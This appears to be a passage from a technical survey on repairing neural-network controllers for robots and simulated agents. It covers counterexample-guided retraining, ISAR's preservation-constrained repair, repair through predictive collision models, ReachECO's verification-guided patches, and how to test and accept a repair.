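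Roy, Smolka and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation*, had an expert that could supply the right actions. In their task, seven simulated flying agents start at random positions and have to form a V. A central planner that sees all the agents can work out good accelerations, but it needs about 1.7 seconds of computing time per decision. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to imitate it. Each agent runs its own copy of the network, which takes 1.5 milliseconds. They then improved the network in rounds:

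1. They ran it from 10,000 random starting positions for 50 steps. Every run that did not end in a V was a counterexample.
2. They took the first k states of each counterexample and ran the planner for 50 steps from each of them.
3. They added the planner's decisions to the training data and retrained the network.
4. They tested it from 10,000 new starting positions, and began another round if the success rate had risen.

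The choice of k matters because the mistake can come at any point in the run. If the network flies well for ten steps and then turns the wrong way, the planner's runs from the first few states may never pass through the situation where the network went wrong. But the last states of a failed run, such as a flock already split in two, often result from earlier mistakes. A repaired network would not get into those states, so training it on them is a waste.

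| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Initial network | 90.08% |
| Counterexamples, k = 10 | 93.04% |
| Counterexamples, k = 30 | 94.95% |
| Counterexamples, k = 35 | 95.16% |
| As much data as for k = 35, but no counterexamples | 90.51% |

In the last row, which is the most informative, tripling the ordinary data hardly helped, while the same amount of data with counterexamples halved the failure rate. The advantage also carried over to larger flocks. With 15 agents, the network trained with counterexamples succeeded in 84% of runs and the other in 75%. The effect of k is less clear, because a larger k also means more data.

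In all four experiments, the last two rounds have exactly the same success rate. That would be very unlikely if each round used new random tests, so some rounds may have shared test cases. The final figure is still sound, because a separate check with 396,140 runs gave 95.11%.

The method depends on an expert that can take over from any state, which can require a lot of computation. The first round with k = 35 required 34,720 planner runs, or more than 800 hours of processor time at 1.7 seconds per decision.

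Robots that handle objects rarely have such a planner, so recent methods get corrections from other sources. In *Skill-Space Shooting for Autonomous Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), a skill from a library takes control where the policy got stuck, and a judge checks whether it solved the problem. The policy then trains only on the successful corrections, because the full recording would also teach it the earlier mistakes. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) slightly changes the failed state in a simulator, keeps the variants that show the same kind of failure, and runs a recovery program from each, so one failure can yield several corrections.

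*RoboFailAtlas* (2026) compares corrections, in which human operators complete the task from states where the policy failed, with ordinary demonstrations from the normal start on two real robot tasks. With equal amounts of extra data, the policy trained on corrections succeeded 7 percentage points more often. Each policy had only 100 trials, so the difference is seven successes and could be due to chance.

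### Why a repair can break what worked

Retraining changes weights that the network also uses in situations it already handles. Suppose a simple controller has one adjustable number, d, and starts braking when an obstacle is d metres away. After a fast start, the car must begin braking at least 40 metres away to stop in time. After a slow start, it arrives too late if it begins braking more than 30 metres away. When d is 25, the car succeeds from slow starts but fails from fast ones. Raising d to 40 fixes the fast starts but breaks the slow ones, and no value of d works for both. A network that also observed the car's speed could handle both, but retraining it only on fast starts might still make it brake too early on slow ones.

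*AeroRSI* (2026) reports this problem in drones that follow written instructions. Corrections often involve turning, so a policy trained only on corrections also turns too often during the rest of the flight. The method uses three measures that make this drift less likely but do not rule it out. It teaches the corrected action without penalising the original one, which may be right elsewhere. It also trains the policy to repeat its current choices in states that need no correction, and it mixes in some corrections from the previous round so the policy doesn't forget them.

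### Repair with preservation

Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, make the protection of working cases a condition of the repair. If S(π) is the set of starting states from which controller π succeeds, the problem is to

choose π′ to maximise the share of failed starting states that it fixes, provided that S(π) ⊆ S(π′)

A solution always exists because the original controller meets the condition. There are infinitely many starting states to check, so Lu and colleagues divide them into small regions. A verifier tries to prove that the controller succeeds from every state in a region. It never approves a region that contains a failure, but it may not approve a safe one. They also run the controller from 100 random states in each region to look for failures. The repair must protect the verified regions, tries to fix those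 with a known failure, and ignores the rest.

Their algorithm, ISAR, works on one failed region at a time and begins with those closest to success. It makes small random changes to all the network's weights and scores the result by

average margin in the failed region + λ × average of ln(margin) over the protected states

The margin is the graded score for a safety rule, and it is negative if the agent broke the rule. Because of the logarithm, losing a given amount of margin lowers the score more when the margin is already small. The score drops by 0.69 when a protected state's margin falls from 2 to 1, and by the same amount when it falls from 0.02 to 0.01.

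ISAR rejects any change that makes a sampled protected state fail. Otherwise, it accepts changes that raise the score and sometimes ones that lower it, which helps it escape local optima. (The printed formula for accepting a lower score, exp(−Δ/τ), exceeds 1 whenever the change Δ is negative, so the minus sign is presumably a mistake.) Once a region is fixed, it becomes protected too. At the end, the verifier checks every region again.

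Only this last check gives a guarantee. During the repair, ISAR only tests samples, so a protected region could fail the final verification, although this never happened in the experiments. Running the verifier after every change would take far too long, since verifying each of Mountain Car's 900 regions took 33 minutes on average.

In the other task, an underwater vehicle had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipe for 30 seconds. The table compares ISAR with the same search without protection.

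| | Underwater vehicle | Mountain Car |
|---|---|---|
| Regions with a known failure | 896 of 2,000 | 523 of 900 |
| Fixed by ISAR | 730 (81.4%) | 123 (23.5%) |
| Fixed without protection | 730 (81.4%) | 189 (36.1%) |
| Verified regions lost by ISAR | 0 of 141 | 0 of 366 |
| Verified regions lost without protection | 9 of 141 | 29 of 366 |

Protection did not reduce the number of repairs on the first task, but it reduced the number by about a third on the second. A third method, which followed the gradient of the score, found no acceptable change on either task.

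The 81.4% figure is weaker evidence of successful repair than it seems, because a region counts as fixed if none of its 100 sampled states fails, and those same states guided the repair. The verifier provides a more independent check, and the number of underwater regions it could verify rose only from 141 to 173.

A second weakness is that ISAR can break the regions it ignores, which are those neither verified nor known to fail. On Mountain Car, 523 regions had a known failure and ISAR fixed 123, which should leave 400, but Lu and colleagues count 410 afterwards. None of the verified regions failed, so if these counts are right, the repair must have broken ten of the 11 ignored regions.

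### Repair through a predictive model

Engineers can repair a controller without an expert's corrections if they have a model that predicts the failure. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Repairing Neural Networks for Safety in Robotic Systems using Predictive Models*, trained a simulated hospital robot to imitate half an hour of joystick driving. The robot often came too close to obstacles. They then let it wander at random for three hours and trained a second network to predict collisions from its range readings.

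The repair turns each prediction into a constraint. Let g be zero if the model predicts no collision and positive otherwise. The policy's weights are adjusted to minimise

(distance from the original actions)² − λg + (μ/2)g²

added up over the states in the demonstrations. Both networks are differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change in each weight would alter the action, and how the new action would alter the predicted collision. The gradient thus supplies the correction that an expert supplied in the V-formation study. After each round, the program increases μ and adjusts λ, so that violations cost more and more, and it stops when no training state violates the constraint. (Majd and colleagues list only the range readings as inputs to the hospital model. It presumably receives the robot's action too, since otherwise no change to the policy could alter its prediction.)

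Over 200 test runs, the repair raised the share of runs that reached the goal from 68.7% to 98.1%, and the share of time the robot stayed at least 30 centimetres from obstacles from 74.4% to 97.8%. Two safe reinforcement learning methods that started from the same policy reached the goal in 72–78% of runs after three more hours of training in the simulator. They needed 18 to 30 hours to get above 90%, but then kept that distance at least 99.4% of the time. The repaired policy was therefore quicker to obtain but less safe than the policies these methods produced with the longer training.

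The accuracy of the collision model limits how well the repair works. When the model was less than 96% accurate, the robot reached the goal in fewer than 90% of runs, although it still kept its distance more than 94% of the time. A model that predicts collisions where there are none makes the policy avoid harmless routes.

Majd and colleagues also repaired the controller of a powered ankle prosthesis to limit the pressure under the heel and how fast the ankle turns. The repair removed at least 99% of the violations in the test data, and the limits held when one person walked with the device. But in states that were already safe, the error in the predicted ankle movement grew by 2% to 30%, depending on the version. Although the penalty for departing from the original behaviour discourages such side effects, it doesn't protect particular states as ISAR does.

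### ReachECO: patches from a failed proof

*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, a method that repairs part of a controller's behaviour without changing the rest. It works on controllers that divide the possible states into cells and take the same action everywhere in a cell. The paper uses a kind of network that training turns into a digital circuit. The network assigns each input to one of a fixed number of intervals, and every combination of intervals is a cell.

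The method starts from an attempt to prove that the controller is safe, and uses the point at which the proof fails:

1. The verifier covers all starting states with boxes. For each box, it calculates a larger box that is certain to contain every state the system can reach by the next decision, and repeats this step by step.
2. If a box could lead to an unsafe state, the program tries other actions there.
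3. If no action helps, the system is already past its last chance. The program goes back one step and looks for an action after which every possible next box still has a safe action. If there is none, it goes back another step.
4. It stores all the safe continuations it has found as a constraint on the controller.
5. A solver picks one action for each cell so that all the constraints hold, and tries to stay close to the original actions.
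6. Verification resumes from the earliest step that the change could affect.

Going back to an earlier step is often necessary because, as with the car on ice, the last chance to prevent a failure can come several steps before it. ReachECO records hopeless regions, where no action can prevent a failure, so it doesn't search them again.

Two constraints can conflict, for example if fixing one failure requires steering left in a cell where fixing another requires steering right. The solver then searches for other continuations that avoid the conflict. If there are none, the program goes back another step for one of the failures.

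The finished repair is a list of corrections:

π′(x) = π(x) + Σ g_q(x) Δ_q

g_q(x) is 1 if state x lies in the repaired cell q and 0 otherwise, and Δ_q is the correction for that cell. Outside the repaired cells the sum is zero, so the output is bit-for-bit identical to the original. A run that passes through a repaired cell can later reach states it would not have reached under the original controller, so the verifier has to check the whole controller again.

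Kresse and colleagues prove three things about the method. First, any controller it returns as repaired is safe from every starting state, either for a set number of steps or forever. Second, it always finishes, because each new constraint rules out the controller that caused the failure and there are only finitely many controllers. Repeated fine-tuning, by contrast, can keep returning to controllers that already failed. Third, it finds a repair if one exists among the actions it searches, the verifier's boxes are tight enough to confirm it, and the solver never runs out of time. If the method finds no repair, a safe controller may still exist. All three results also assume that the equations for the system's motion are correct.

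In the first benchmark, a car must avoid hitting the one ahead and can brake roughly ten times as hard as a real car. Five controllers crashed in 12% to 33% of 1,000 test runs before the repair and in none afterwards. Average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, mainly because the repaired controllers avoided the large penalty for crashing. The next table compares the repairs when the program is given in advance the states from which a crash is unavoidable.

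| Repair | Time | States with a changed action | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | 2 s | 8% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning the same controllers | 25 s | 97% | Yes |
| Fine-tuning ordinary networks | 1,760 s | 48% | Yes |
| Patching an ordinary network | 88 s | 1% | No |

The patched network started out safer, and the verifier could not handle its altered structure. ReachECO was not given the hopeless states in advance. It took 19 seconds and changed 13% of the states, but its only candidate correction was full braking. Reinforcement learning with a safety reward was not given the hopeless states either, and none of its five runs produced a controller that was safe in every test.

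In the second benchmark, a spacecraft has to approach a dock slowly. ReachECO certified all three controllers in 15 to 65 minutes. One needed no changes and one needed changes in five cells. The third had broken the speed limit in 24% of test runs and needed changes in 3,309 cells, less than a thousandth of a percent of the total.

In the third benchmark, a car steers around two obstacles. The original controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs, which by the 3/n rule only shows a failure rate below 0.3%. Its safety proof failed at the third step. After 42 seconds, ReachECO had changed 39 of 40,000 cells, and the new controller passed verification. The test runs hardly ever reach some of these cells. They may contain rare failures that random testing missed, or they may have been safe all along and the proof failed because the verifier's boxes were too large.

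These systems have only two to four state variables, and the search takes a lot of computation when the last chance lies many steps back. Patches also do not generalise. Suppose a patch in the grid world makes the agent go left instead of up when it leaves the dead end and sees the pit above it. Seven other squares in view can each be open, a wall or a pit, so the same flaw can appear in 3⁷ = 2,187 observations, and each needs its own entry. Retraining on a few dozen of them might fix them all, but it risks breaking something else.

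### Howard's repair loop

Howard proposes combining a rule layer with changes inside the network. He reports no repaired controller and no measurements, so the rest of this section describes a design.

The first part is a "governor", a short program between the policy and the motors. It reads features of the world and the output of probes, which are simple formulas that use the network's activations to estimate quantities such as the distance to a threat. Its rules might make an indecisive agent keep to its plan for several steps, send it to rest when its energy runs low, or block an action that breaks a safety rule. Genetic programming would evolve these rules on the stored failures, scoring them separately on how much they reduce indecision and how well the agent does the task. Engineers can read and edit the evolved rules.

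In the second part, when a probe signals trouble, the program adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations of the network's second-to-last layer to steer the network away from the bad action. Engineers can use activation patching to look for places where such an edit might work. The edit doesn't change the weights, so engineers can switch it off.

The third part is fine-tuning on the stored failures, with a loss that adds penalties to the usual objective:

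L = L_task + λ₁ × replanning + λ₂ × changes of goal + λ₃ × time spent frozen + λ₄ × detours + λ₅ × energy

Finally, the agent runs with the governor switched on, and the policy trains to imitate the governor's choices until it makes the same choices on its own. Engineers can then remove most of the rules and keep a few as a backup. Howard would repeat the loop whenever monitoring finds new failures.

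The order makes sense because rules can stop the harm while slower training goes on. But several steps are hard to judge without a trial. The agent in Howard's only experiment plans with A*, so it has no network activations to probe or edit. Replanning and goal changes are measured as counts, which have no useful gradient, so the fine-tuning would need reinforcement learning or a smooth substitute. The weights λ also matter, because a heavy penalty on freezing could teach an agent to move when it ought to wait.

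### Accepting a repair

Howard would accept a repair only if it improves behaviour on all the stored failures, does not worsen performance on ordinary tasks, and is the actual cause of the improvement. Engineers check the last condition by switching the repair off to see whether the failure returns. They should also test the repaired controller with a new search for failures.

Engineers first test the repair by rerunning each stored failure with its original noise and then with new random seeds. A repaired policy that passes only with the original noise may have learned to handle just that noise sequence. Engineers should also keep some failures out of the repair, since a policy can memorise the ones it trained on.

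Testing a repaired policy on ordinary tasks takes more runs than engineers might expect. By the 3/n rule, a policy that completes 10,000 runs without a failure could still have a new flaw 30 times as common as the dead end in the grid world. Engineers should also check that the policy has not become too cautious.

This test is much easier after a local patch than after retraining, which could change any run. If the engineers have recordings of old successful runs, they can check which ones pass through a repaired cell. The others would go exactly as before, provided the noise is the same, so only the affected runs need repeating.

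A repair made with a patch, a rule or an activation edit is easy to switch off. If the failure does not return, something else removed it, such as an update to the simulator. Restoring a retrained network's old weights shows only that the training made a difference, not that the counterexamples did. Testing the effect of the counterexamples requires a control network given the same amount of extra training on ordinary data. The V-formation study included such a control. Without it, Roy and colleagues could not have known whether their network had improved because of the counterexamples or because it had seen more data.

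The stored failures all come from searches against the old policy, so they reveal little about flaws that the repair created or left in place. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner, for example, seldom lost to the original adversary but often lost to a new one. Engineers should therefore run a new search against the repaired policy, starting from both random scenarios and variants of the old failures. They should run the same search on the old policy, with the same budget, and compare how many distinct, valid failures each search finds. A second search method is also useful, because a policy repaired with failures from one method may still have flaws that method tends to miss.

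None of the repair experiments in this section included such a search. Roy et al. and Majd et al. used random tests, and Lu et al. combined sampled states with a verifier. Kresse et al.'s proof is stronger than any search because it covers every starting state in the set, but it holds only for the equations they assumed. A search in a more detailed simulator could still find failures that those equations leave out.
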